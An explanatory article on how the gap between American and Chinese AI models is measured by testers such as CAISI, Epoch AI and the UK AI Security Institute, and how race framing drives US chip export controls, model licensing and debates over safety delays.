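# How the US–China AI ranking shapes American export policy and safety delays

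## The US–China comparison and the decisions that rest on it

American and Chinese companies build almost all of the world's most capable artificial intelligence systems, and people in Washington and Silicon Valley constantly compare the two groups by test scores, rankings, and the number of months by which the best Chinese system trails the best American one. They use these comparisons to argue about which computer chips American firms may sell abroad, who may use American AI systems, and whether a company may hold a system back while it checks that the system is safe. The Straits Times' *Five ways the US and China clash over AI* (2026) quotes President Donald Trump as saying on 13 September 2026, "whoever wins AI, wins." This way of talking, usually called race framing, describes AI development as a contest between nations that one side wins and the other loses.

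Public argument often confuses three separate questions: how far ahead the United States is, how far ahead people say it is, and what policy should follow. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research institute GovAI, observes that evaluations over the past year have consistently placed Chinese models behind American ones, while people in the American debate still describe China as catching up or about to win. Qian blames anxiety and thinks Americans mistake Chinese ambitions for achievements. That explanation is hard to test, but the mismatch between the evaluations and the public debate is clear. People who agree that there is a race can also disagree about what to do. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* recounts how the Biden administration treated the race as a reason to cut China off from advanced chips, and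 how the Trump administration used the same story to defend a very different policy.

### The developers and their models

An AI model is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, that a computer adjusts during training. A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI models at a given time. Five American companies dominate the comparison: OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes the Claude models; Google; Meta, which owns Facebook; and xAI, Elon Musk's company, which some reports now call SpaceXAI. The Chinese companies that recur are DeepSeek, Moonshot AI (a Beijing start-up that makes the Kimi models), Z.ai (also known as Zhipu, which makes the GLM models) and Alibaba (an e-commerce group that makes the Qwen models).

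AI model rankings change quickly. According to ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026), Moonshot's Kimi K3 ranked third in July 2026 on the index of Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks models. By mid-September it had fallen to ninth because Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI had released newer models. In November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led the same index, and that models from nearly every big Western developer ranked between it and Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best Chinese entry. The gap by which the best Chinese model trails the best American one had for some time been about six months, according to Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard*.

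Chinese AI developers differ in how they fund their work. Alibaba can pay for AI out of its other businesses, whereas Hindustan Times describes DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai as unprofitable labs that must keep releasing models to raise money to keep operating. These three labs would have a reason to hurry even if nobody in Washington or Beijing spoke of a race. They are also small. According to Qian, DeepSeek had one-twentieth as many staff as Anthropic at the end of 2025.

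Most leading Chinese models are open-weight, meaning the developer publishes the trained parameters and anyone can download and run the model. Once people have copied it, nobody can recall it. Most leading American models are closed. The company keeps the parameters, and customers use the model over the internet through a website or an application programming interface (API), which lets their own software send it requests. The company can change the model, restrict it to certain customers or switch it off.

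Open weights have also helped Chinese models spread among American businesses. *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* (MacCarthy, 2026) lists the search company Perplexity, the delivery company DoorDash and the legal software firm Harvey among their users. It also cites an analyst's estimate that Chinese open models account for more than a third of business use on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models. The share among American companies overall may well be lower, because OpenRouter's customers have chosen a service built for switching between models. The contrast between open Chinese models and closed American ones may also fade, since MacCarthy reports that Beijing is moving towards keeping its most capable models closed and limiting them to approved users.

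### Compute, distillation and exports

Compute is the computing power, mostly from specialised chips, that developers use to train and run models. The American company Nvidia designs the chips that developers want most. A developer can buy chips or rent time on chips in somebody else's data centre, possibly in another country. Lawyers and officials call this renting "remote access".

Pretraining builds a model's basic abilities from a huge body of data, and post-training then refines how the model handles particular tasks. In VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026; VOA writes "SI", for superintelligence, where most outlets write "AI"), Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, expects US limits on rented compute to hurt mainly the pretraining runs behind new flagship models. He expects US obstacles to copying to hurt post-training,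 and so the smaller updates that come between flagships. The division is probably less clean. Qian cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that post-training will take 55% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined compute by late 2026, up from about 5% in early 2024. If Chinese developers follow the same path, a shortage of chips will hurt them at both stages.

The copying at issue is distillation, which means training one model to imitate another's outputs so that it acquires some of the other's abilities. A developer collects these outputs by sending a stronger model a large number of questions and saving its answers, along with its reasoning where available. Developers everywhere use distillation, often on their own models, and the dispute is over using it on a competitor's model without permission. The US government has accused half a dozen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek,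 Moonshot, Z.ai and Alibaba's AI unit, of distilling American models on an industrial scale. The Straits Times reports that China's government calls the accusation unfounded. Moonshot has told Chinese media that Kimi K3's gains came from changes to the model's design. Distillation is one form of fast-following, which means catching up by using what the leader has already released, published or proven.

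An export control is a legal rule that requires a government licence before a good, software or technology goes to certain foreign users. The rule also covers giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States, which the law calls a deemed export. If an American laboratory shows controlled source code to a Canadian engineer on a temporary visa in its San Francisco office, it has legally exported that code to Canada. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed exports* sets out an exemption for permanent residents and naturalised citizens, but AI laboratories hire from all over the world, and many of their staff are neither.

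A safety delay holds back a model's training, internal use or release so that it can be tested or given more safeguards. People often think only of delayed release, which still lets the company use the model. If a company finishes a model in June and releases it in September, its engineers may already be using it to build the next one in the meantime. Pacing goes further by deliberately limiting how fast frontier capabilities grow, so that more powerful models are created later. In a race, a company that delays a release loses sales and users for a while, whereas pacing gives up some of the technical lead unless the other side slows down too.

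### Three decisions, and who takes them

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides which chips may be sold abroad, under a law written by Congress, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The departments of State, Defense and Energy sit with Commerce on the committee that approves additions to the Entity List, the register of foreign organisations that face special licence requirements. The White House can also take the lead. When BIS issued a rule on remote access to chips in November 2026, its announcement said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written it. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) interprets this as a sign of a split inside the government over whether to issue the rule. US permission to sell a chip does not guarantee a sale. Hindustan Times notes that China has in effect blocked imports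 of the H200, an older Nvidia chip that Washington had cleared for the Chinese market.

The official case for controlling chips rests on more than the ranking of AI companies. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) named weapons, military decision-making and human rights abuses as the uses to prevent, although one official also mentioned China's ambition to lead the world in AI. The ranking matters mainly in the wider debate, where people treat compute as the point at which the United States can slow a rival. *A Costly Illusion of Control*, a critical 2025 essay in the Cairo Review, traces that idea to researchers who wanted to limit the misuse of advanced AI by anyone, and who narrowed their attention to China around 2021 and 2022. The essay argues that this shift was a mistake, because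 worldwide safety rules cannot work without China and the controls make Chinese participation less likely. Supporters of the controls reply that a larger American lead buys time for safety work. Both effects could be real, in which case the dispute is over which is larger.

**Who may use American models.** American developers make the first decision through their terms of service. MacCarthy writes that they officially refuse users in China, though many Chinese researchers get access through overseas proxies. Until 2026 the government largely left this decision to the companies. On 12 June Commerce sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person, including the company's own foreign employees, could access two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic told customers in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it had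 to disable both models for everyone to comply. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the licence requirement the first known use of American export controls on a particular frontier model. Commerce lifted the restrictions on 30 June (Miller, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, 2026).

MacCarthy thinks officials made the decision at least partly because they suspected Chinese entities could use the models to attack American infrastructure. The letter also cited a regulation on military intelligence that applies to named countries, including China and Russia. Yet the licence requirement covered foreigners of every nationality, and *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, a law firm analysis in Mondaq, finds no precedent for such a broad requirement on those grounds.

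It is unsettled whether Commerce had the power to do this or to issue its November rule on rented chips. For years BIS had advised companies that letting a customer use software or computing power remotely was not an export. The Remote Access Security Act, a bill before Congress, would give BIS authority over remote access, and BIS had lobbied for it. The bill had not become law when Commerce took either action. One of Anthropic's customers has sued over the June letter, so judges may decide part of the question.

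**The company decides whether to hold a model back for safety.** An executive order that Trump issued on 2 June 2026 set up a mechanism for developers and the government to work together on the release of frontier models, but developers take part voluntarily. Even so, later that month another American developer, which Mondaq leaves unnamed, showed its new models to the government before launch and, at the government's request, released them first to a small group of partners. MacCarthy calls the whole arrangement a de facto licensing regime. The label fits the June letter better than the executive order, because officials used export controls to take finished models away from users. That power is different from requiring a developer to test a model before training it further or using it internally, which Congress could do by statute.

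### From the 2017 plan to the disputes of 2026

The comparison became this important in under ten years. On 20 July 2017 China's State Council released a national AI plan, available in English as DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017). The council aimed to make China the world's primary AI innovation centre by 2030 and admitted that the country still lagged in basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips. Transformer dates American fears of losing a race from that year. On 7 October 2022 the Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced chips and the equipment for making them. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a model that cost less than similar American ones, and stock markets around the world fell into turmoil. The disputes of 2026 began in June with the letter to Anthropic. After Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, a White House official accused it of obtaining Nvidia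 chips illegally and using them remotely through Thailand, which China's government disputes. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development of frontier models and Trump rejected new guardrails, though Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed at a summit in late September to open a dialogue on AI. On 19 November the Commerce Department's rule on overseas data centres that rent compute to Chinese companies took effect.

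That rule may soon enlarge the American lead. VOA, citing Reuters, reports that Z.ai's next flagship model, due in November, is behind schedule and could slip into 2027 or later. Chan expects the gap to widen in the near term. Some people in Washington would welcome a wider gap on safety grounds. Several told Qian that tighter controls on chips and distillation would put the United States further ahead and so make it more comfortable with pacing, but nobody had a clear answer when she asked how far ahead would be enough. A country that is months ahead has time for more testing, but its companies and officials may come to see each month of testing as a month of lead lost, so it is unclear whether being ranked ahead makes a country more willing to wait.

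## How the gap between American and Chinese models is measured

Every figure for the American lead is based on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks that testers give to many models and mark in the same way. The best-known official figure comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US Commerce Department unit that tests AI models. On 1 May 2026 it put DeepSeek V4 Pro, the most capable Chinese model it had tested until then, about eight months behind the American frontier (CAISI, 2026). DeepSeek's own published scores had put the model level with American models only two months old. Most of the disagreement comes from which tests people choose and how they convert scores into months.

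### How CAISI arrived at eight months

CAISI tested V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in five domains. Two were held out, meaning their questions are not public. A developer can train a model on public questions, sometimes unintentionally, because training data collected from the web can include the questions and answers. The table compares V4 Pro's scores with those of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, from April.

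| Domain | Benchmark | Task | V4 Pro | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | CTF-Archive-Diamond | Difficult hacking puzzles | 32% (estimated from a subset) | 46% | 71% |
| Software engineering | SWE-Bench Verified | Fix reported faults in real code | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| Software engineering | PortBench (held out) | Rewrite a tool in another programming language | 44% | 60% | 78% |
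| Natural sciences | FrontierScience | Olympiad and PhD-level problems | 74% | 72% | 79% |
| Natural sciences | GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level multiple-choice questions | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 semi-private (held out) | Abstract puzzles | 46% | 63% | 79% |
| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME-2025 | Competition problems | 97% | 92% | 100% |
| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | Competition problems | 96% | 95% | 96% |
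| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | Competition problems | 96% | 94% | 99% |

V4 Pro beat Opus 4.6 on all three mathematics tests and trailed it by 14 to 17 percentage points on hacking, code porting and abstract puzzles. To get from this mixed picture to one number per model, CAISI borrowed a technique from exam scoring called item response theory. It treats the models as students and the tasks as exam questions, and it estimates how able each student is and how hard each question is from the same set of answers. CAISI used the simplest version:

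success probability = σ(θ − δ)

Here θ (theta) is the model's ability, δ (delta) is the task's difficulty, and σ (sigma) is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), which turns any number into a probability. A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty solves it half the time, and its chances increase as θ rises relative to δ. Statisticians call this a one-parameter model because tasks differ only in difficulty. Nobody knows θ or δ in advance, so CAISI used software to find the values that best fit the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks, more than the nine above.

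CAISI made the reasonable choice to weight the five domains equally, and the benchmarks equally within each domain. The three mathematics tests therefore share a fifth of the total weight, while the hacking puzzles and the abstract puzzles, where V4 Pro had some of its weakest results, count for a fifth each. If CAISI had weighted the nine tests equally, mathematics would have made up a third of the total, and V4 Pro would probably have scored closer to the American models.

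V4 Pro scored 800. To express the gap in months, CAISI matched it with an American model that performed about as well, GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier. CAISI also drew a straight trend line through each country's successive record-setting models, and the American line ran roughly eight months ahead of the Chinese one.

V4 Pro's score has a statistical margin of error of plus or minus 28 points. If GPT-5 scored near 800 in August 2025 and GPT-5.5 reached 1260 in April 2026, the American frontier rose by almost 60 points a month, so 28 points is about half a month of progress. The choice of tests can change the estimated gap by much more than that, as DeepSeek's figure of two months shows.

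### What 460 points mean

CAISI's scale is based on odds, which are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. Every 200 points triple the odds of solving a given task. Opus 4.6 scored 999, about 200 points above V4 Pro, so its odds are about three times as good. GPT-5.5 scored 1260, which is 460 points above V4 Pro, so its odds are about 12.5 times as good (3 to the power 460/200). The tripling is a rounded figure. In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) described the scale as 400 points for ten times the odds, which would make GPT-5.5's odds about 14 times as good as V4 Pro's.

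If V4 Pro succeeded in 20% of attempts at a hypothetical task, such as finding and repairing a fault in a payroll program, its odds of success would be 20 to 80, or 0.25. On the same task, Opus 4.6 would have odds of 0.75, a success rate of 43%, and GPT-5.5 would have odds of 3.1, a success rate of 76%. In the formula, θ − δ would be about −1.4 for V4 Pro and +1.1 for GPT-5.5.

The effect of the same 460-point gap depends on how hard the task is. If V4 Pro solves an easy task 90% of the time, GPT-5.5 solves it 99% of the time, and a user would hardly notice the difference. If V4 Pro solves a hard task 2% of the time, GPT-5.5 solves it about 20% of the time. The difference in percentage points is largest for tasks of medium difficulty.

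The odds ratios for whole benchmarks are smaller than 12.5. On the hacking puzzles, for instance, scores of 71% and 32% give an odds ratio of about 5. A benchmark mixes tasks that both models nearly always solve with tasks that both nearly always fail, which brings their average scores closer together. The formula also gives each model only one ability score, so a model that excels at mathematics and struggles with hacking gets an intermediate score that may not describe its ability in either.

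### Other measurements

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines dozens of benchmarks into the Epoch Capabilities Index. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) explains that the index also uses item response theory, but estimates both how difficult each benchmark is and how sharply scores on it rise as models improve. Epoch found that Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months from 2023 to the end of 2025. The gap was widest, at 14 months, just before a Chinese model first passed GPT-4 in May 2024, and narrowest at four months.

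For each day, Epoch takes the best Chinese score so far and counts back to the last day when the leading American model scored no higher, ignoring differences of less than a point. CAISI instead counted from the release of the American model that V4 Pro matched, which gives a longer gap. GPT-5 scores 150 on Epoch's index, and in Epoch's data no American model beat it by more than a point until Google released Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November 2025. A Chinese model that scored 150 in late April 2026 would be about eight months behind by CAISI's method, which counts from GPT-5's release, and about five by Epoch's, which counts from Gemini 3 Pro's.

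CAISI appears to have published no further evaluation of a Chinese model in the last months of 2026, so the latest figures come from private groups. In late November, Tom's Hardware reported that Epoch put the gap at six to seven months. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* gives the same range, and 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* gives six and a half months. All three figures may well come from the same index, in which case they are not independent measurements.

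*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, compares the hacking ability of open-weight and closed models, rather than of Chinese and American ones, but both of its open-weight models are Chinese. AISI gave each model five attempts at 70 short tasks. GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June, did about as well as American models four months older, and V4 Pro matched one five months older. AISI also ran a simulated attack on a corporate network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which came out almost seven months earlier. AISI therefore puts the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. It treats the network attack as weaker evidence because it has few such simulations.

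Later that month the two governments' testers, UK AISI and CAISI, jointly tested Moonshot's newly released Kimi K3. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that it scored 32% on ExploitBench, which gives a model 41 known weaknesses in the software that runs code inside the Chrome browser and measures how far it gets towards a working attack. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* puts the average for leading American models at 76%. Those models took full control of the target in 20 of the 41 cases on average, while Kimi K3 did so in none. In the simulated network attack, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the best American models, though it completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts.

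Other comparisons suggest a much smaller gap. Caixin Global (2026) reports that Stanford's AI Index, an annual survey of the field, put the best American and Chinese models 2.7% apart in April. The Straits Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* reports that Bloomberg Intelligence estimated the gap at 3% in October, based on the LiveBench benchmark. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* reports that China's GLM-5.2 scored 51 on Artificial Analysis's index in June, compared with 56 for the American model Claude Opus 4.8.

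| Who measured | When | What they compared | Result | Unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | May 2026 | V4 Pro with US models, five domains | 8 | Months |
| CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) with GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | About 6, from the release dates | Months |
| Epoch AI | 2023 to December 2025 | Best Chinese with best US model | 7 on average, range 4 to 14 | Months |
| Epoch AI, reported by Tom's Hardware | November 2026 | Best Chinese with best US model | 6 to 7 | Months |
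| Epoch AI | January to May 2026 | Best open-weight with best closed model | 4 on average | Months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Open-weight with closed models, hacking only | 4 to 7 | Months |
| UK AISI and CAISI | July 2026 | Kimi K3 with leading US models on ExploitBench | 32 against 76 | Score in % |
| Artificial Analysis | June 2026 | GLM-5.2 with Opus 4.8 | 51 against 56 | Index points |
| Artificial Analysis | November 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro with Claude Fable 5.2 | 47 against 65 | Index points, after a change of method |
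| Stanford, reported by Caixin Global | April 2026 | Top models of each country | 2.7 | % difference |
| Bloomberg Intelligence | October 2026 | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash with the best Anthropic model on LiveBench | 81.1 against 83.4, or about 3 | % difference |

### Why the figures disagree

A percentage difference and a gap in months can both be correct for the same pair of models. On LiveBench, DeepSeek trailed by 2.3 points, just under 3% of the American score. Converting that to months requires knowing how long American models took to gain their last 2.3 points. Gaining points near the top of a test can take a long time, because only the hardest questions are left. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) sets Stanford's finding of near parity beside a former White House adviser's estimate of a six- to nine-month lead as if one had to be wrong, even though they use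 different units.

An easy test can hide a gap altogether. El Financiero's *La IA china acorta distancias* (2026), a Spanish-language version of a Bloomberg Businessweek article, describes an experiment in which seven American and Chinese models each built a website for a fictional coffee shop. Most of the sites worked perfectly. The result is useful to a business that needs a website, but the test cannot rank models that can all do the job. CAISI's mathematics tests have nearly the same problem, since every model in the table scored above 90%.

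Public tests also tend to overstate the ability of models whose developers prepared for them. V4 Pro trailed GPT-5.5 by 7 points on the public SWE-Bench Verified and by 34 on PortBench, which is kept private. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 in coding ability, but CAISI found it well below the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench. Leaked questions cannot fully explain these results, because V4 Pro did even worse on CAISI's hacking puzzles, which come from a public collection. Those puzzles and PortBench both require a model to work through a long series of steps with software tools, and Chinese models may be weaker at that.

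Developers in both countries commonly tune their models to benchmarks. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, thought Kimi K3's brittleness suggested its makers had tuned it to the tests, though he co-founded Anthropic, a competitor. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* calls subtle tuning the industry standard and notes that many companies buy training data for the benchmarks where they trail.

Developers also choose which results to publish. Moonshot reported results on 35 benchmarks for Kimi K3, which beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12. According to scaling01, 24 of the 35 tested image understanding or multi-step work with tools, and none covered hacking, biology or chemistry. Z.ai published no hacking results for GLM-5.2 either.

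The gap varies widely by domain, and Chinese models were strongest in mathematics well before 2026. When CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking in late 2025, the model beat GPT-5 by 93% to 92% on one mathematics competition but scored 40% to GPT-5's 74% on a set of hacking exercises. Kimi K3's results also varied by domain. On 17 July 2026, the day after Kimi K3's release, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that the model had beaten the top American models in a ranking of web-page coding by Arena, a service that ranks models by people's votes. Six days later the British and American testers published their hacking results. The headline described the Arena ranking fairly but not the overall gap.

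Even two broad indexes can disagree about one model. The analyst scaling01 calculated that Kimi K3 trailed the American frontier by about a month and a half on Artificial Analysis's index. The gap was about five months on a preliminary score that scaling01 calculated using Epoch's method. Artificial Analysis sets the weights of its component tests by hand, and in July it gave 58% of the total weight to multi-step work and short coding problems. scaling01 regards Artificial Analysis's index as a measure of everyday usefulness and Epoch's as the better guide to general ability. Artificial Analysis has since changed its method. GLM-5.2 scored 51 in June and the best Chinese score in November was 47, but because the method changed, the lower number does not show that Chinese models got worse.

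### Models that nobody outside the company can test

CAISI, AISI and Epoch date models by their public release, which can come well after a company's own staff start using them. Anthropic launched Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, but according to scaling01 its employees could use a version from 24 February, six weeks earlier. It is unclear whether this was the version later launched. Chinese companies presumably have unreleased models too, but scaling01 suspects that American companies spend longer on safety testing, and that this could make the real gap about a month longer than the measured one.

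Measuring the gap by release dates makes a country's lead look smaller when its companies delay models for safety. Suppose an American company finishes a model in January and a Chinese company releases an equally good one in July. If the American company releases its model at once, the measured gap is six months. If it spends three months on tests and releases the model in April, the measured gap is three months, although neither company has become better or worse at building models. People who then cite the smaller lead as a reason to stop testing are relying partly on an effect of the testing itself.

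scaling01 thought something like this was already happening in July 2026, when Kimi K3 looked so close to the frontier. American companies, in this view, were holding back their strongest models because of legal uncertainty over releasing them. Outsiders cannot check such a claim at the time, and companies have an interest in hinting that they have something better in reserve.

### Criticism of CAISI

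CAISI ranks American companies against their foreign rivals, and it belongs to a government that wants the American companies to win. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* says that CAISI "likely has its own political agenda" and notes that CAISI's chart showed a widening gap in May, while Artificial Analysis showed a steady one. CAISI has given critics some reason for suspicion. In the press release for its first report on Chinese models, in September 2025, the Commerce Secretary said that "American AI dominates", and CAISI described itself as a key part of the effort to advance American leadership in AI.

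Other critics object to the private tests. Doolpa's *NIST CAISI Evaluation Lands* (2026), a minor technology site's account of the reaction, mentions a popular forum thread that called the evaluation a hit piece. The complaint was that held-out tests put open-weight models at a disadvantage because their makers cannot prepare for them. This objection looks weak, since the makers of closed models cannot prepare for them either. A stronger objection is that CAISI downloads Chinese models and runs them on its own servers but reaches American models through online services, so its private questions pass through other companies' systems. Nothing suggests that anyone has misused the questions, but only the tests of American models carry this risk.

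CAISI can answer some of these objections. It chose its benchmarks before seeing the results, so it could not drop tests on which V4 Pro did well. It published its formula, weights and most of its settings, and it reproduced DeepSeek's own score on GPQA-Diamond to check that it was running the model properly. For GLM-5.2, it used a prompt that Z.ai recommends for mathematics, because the model's scores were 5 to 10% lower without it.

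These steps rule out some errors better than others. A matching score on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice test, does not show that CAISI's set-up gets a model's best performance on long tasks with tools, where V4 Pro trailed most. CAISI notes that its SWE-Bench Verified scores tend to be lower than other testers', probably because of differences in prompts, supporting software and the amount of text it lets a model generate. Fixing the benchmarks in advance prevents cherry-picking afterwards, but a tester can still choose benchmarks that favour one side. Outsiders cannot check PortBench while it is private.

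The strongest evidence in CAISI's favour is that its later results were less flattering to American companies and agreed with a foreign tester's. In July it found GLM-5.2 similar to GPT-5.2 overall, a gap of about six months, and similar to Opus 4.6 at hacking, a gap of about four months. AISI also found GLM-5.2 similar to Opus 4.6 on its short hacking tasks. But the drop from eight months to six should not count as a trend, because the GLM-5.2 report includes no test of abstract reasoning, where V4 Pro had done badly two months earlier.

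### What a gap in months can tell a policymaker

The figures are most useful for estimating how much warning defenders have. Nobody can recall an open-weight model or stop its users from removing the safeguards, so AISI treats the gap as the time defenders have to fix weaknesses, using the best closed models, before attackers get similar abilities without restrictions. In its 2026 results, that time is four to seven months. A hacking-only figure is better for this purpose than a general index, and AISI warns against applying its figure to anything else.

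The measured gap is how long ago American models were as good as the best Chinese models are now. Officials usually want to know instead when Chinese developers will match today's best American models. The two figures differ when the best American models have just improved sharply, because Chinese developers have yet to match that improvement. By extending the Chinese trend line on Epoch's index, scaling01 estimated that Chinese models would reach the level of Mythos Preview in March 2027, 11 months after its launch, with a plausible range of about 9 to 14 months. By the backward-looking measure, the same analysis put Kimi K3 only about five months behind. 80,000 Hours treats the backward-looking gap as a forecast when it tells readers to expect from China in about six months whatever worries them about American AI now. Scaling01's projection is not a reliable forecast either, because it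 extends a line drawn through only a few releases.

A gap in months also leaves out how widely a country can use its models. A country with more computing power can run more copies of an equally good model, and 80,000 Hours estimates that the US has roughly 16 times as much AI computing power as China. Price, however, can favour Chinese models. In the coffee-shop experiment, building the site cost $48.99 with Claude Fable 5, $11.91 with Kimi K3 and $4.08 with Alibaba's Qwen 3.7 Max. A company choosing a model for routine work may care more about that difference than about a six-month lead in ability.

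A seven-month lead would let American companies stop for seven months and still be level only if Chinese developers kept the same pace regardless of what American ones did. Chinese progress seems to depend partly on American work, since ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese developers would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow it.

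## How companies describe the race and what they ask for

At a conference in September 2025, Dario Amodei said that selling advanced chips to China was "mortgaging our future as a country". Lisa Su, who runs the American chip designer AMD, agreed that the most advanced chips should stay under export control, but also wanted American technology to spread around the world. Senator Ted Cruz put beating China ahead of regulating AI, according to Axios' *Race with China divides AI leaders, policymakers* (2025).

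All three assumed that the United States must stay ahead of China. That assumption leaves most policy questions open, because each speaker can choose what to be ahead in. Companies that sell models tend to compare models, while companies that sell chips tend to look at whose chips the world uses.

### Five companies and their yardsticks

When the White House collected comments for its AI Action Plan in early 2025, OpenAI warned of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030". Google wrote that policy decisions would determine the outcome of a global competition. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), a critique of deregulation in the name of the race, quotes both submissions as signs of how thoroughly the industry has adopted the language of national security. Any company could use Google's wording to support a request, because refusing would then look like helping China.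 OpenAI's requests included relief from state AI laws and the freedom to train on copyrighted material, which would both be very valuable to the company even if China had no AI industry.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, used the rivalry to ask for permission to sell chips to China. In 2025 the Commerce Department blocked Chinese sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier export limits. Phenomenal World (2025) reports that Huang lobbied Trump in person and argued that America is better off if China depends on American-designed chips. Trump then dropped the ban. By Huang's standard, a Chinese model trained on Nvidia chips is partly an American success, though it is a failure of export policy by Amodei's standard.

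Anthropic's head of national security, Tarun Chhabra, answered the dependence argument before a Senate subcommittee that December. In *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, Chhabra (2025) said that Beijing wants to free itself from foreign suppliers while making other countries rely on Chinese ones. He expected China to buy American technology only until it could make its own. The two sides disagree about what Chinese buyers will do once they have a good domestic chip. China's later decision to block imports of the H200 fits Chhabra's account of Beijing's intentions. It also makes the sales he opposed look less dangerous, since chips that Beijing keeps out cannot strengthen Chinese developers.

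Su and Chhabra both want to export the American "AI stack", the layers of technology an AI service needs, from chips to applications. Their definitions of it differ, but each includes the speaker's own product. Su described a stack based on American technology, while Chhabra insisted on the full version, with American models running on American chips in American data centres.

Scale AI, which prepares training data and works for the Pentagon, measured the race by military use. Its chief executive at the time, Alexandr Wang, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much as the United States on AI, and that the country that brought new technology into war-fighting fastest would win. He was probably talking about government or military budgets, because American companies outspend Chinese ones. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* reports that Alibaba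 plans to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, while Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone.

The table compares these positions. Meta's entry comes from Mark Zuckerberg's Senate testimony in 2018, when the company was still called Facebook.

| Company | Yardstick | Claim about China | Request | Commercial interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Which country leads in AI by 2030 | The Communist Party is determined to overtake America | Relief from state AI laws; freedom to train on copyrighted work | Lower legal costs and cheaper data |
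| Anthropic | Model ability first, with compute as the main input | Chinese labs stay close through chip loopholes and distillation | Tighter controls on chips and chipmaking tools; action against distillation; support for exports of American AI | Weaker competitors, less copying, more foreign customers |
| Nvidia | Whose chips developers depend on | China is less of a threat if it relies on American designs | Permission to sell the H20 | Chinese sales |
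| Meta (2018) | Freedom to develop products such as facial recognition | Chinese competitors under different rules would pull ahead | No restrictions on such work | Avoiding regulation after a privacy scandal |
| Scale AI | Speed of military adoption | China spends three times as much on AI | A larger Pentagon AI budget | Defence contracts |

### Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028

The fullest company statement on the race is Anthropic's *2028*, published on 14 May 2026. It divides the competition into four fronts: which countries build the most capable models, which use AI best at home, whose AI the rest of the world uses, and which stay politically stable through the economic change. Anthropic considers model ability the most important because it drives the military balance and helps decide what customers buy. The company objects to the word "race" because it suggests a finish line, but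 a few paragraphs later calls the contest "a race for compute".

Anthropic argues that more compute improves models and also helps researchers find better training methods, because they need chips to run experiments. It says China cannot make enough chips, and cites an analysis of company plans in which Huawei, China's main AI chipmaker, produces 4% as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. In Anthropic's account, Chinese developers keep up because they have talented staff, smuggle chips or rent them abroad, and distil American models. If Washington stops the smuggling, overseas rental and distillation, Anthropic says, American models could be 12 to 24 months ahead by 2028. If it does not, Chinese models stay a few months behind, and China may gain more from them than America does from its own by adopting them faster and selling them more cheaply.

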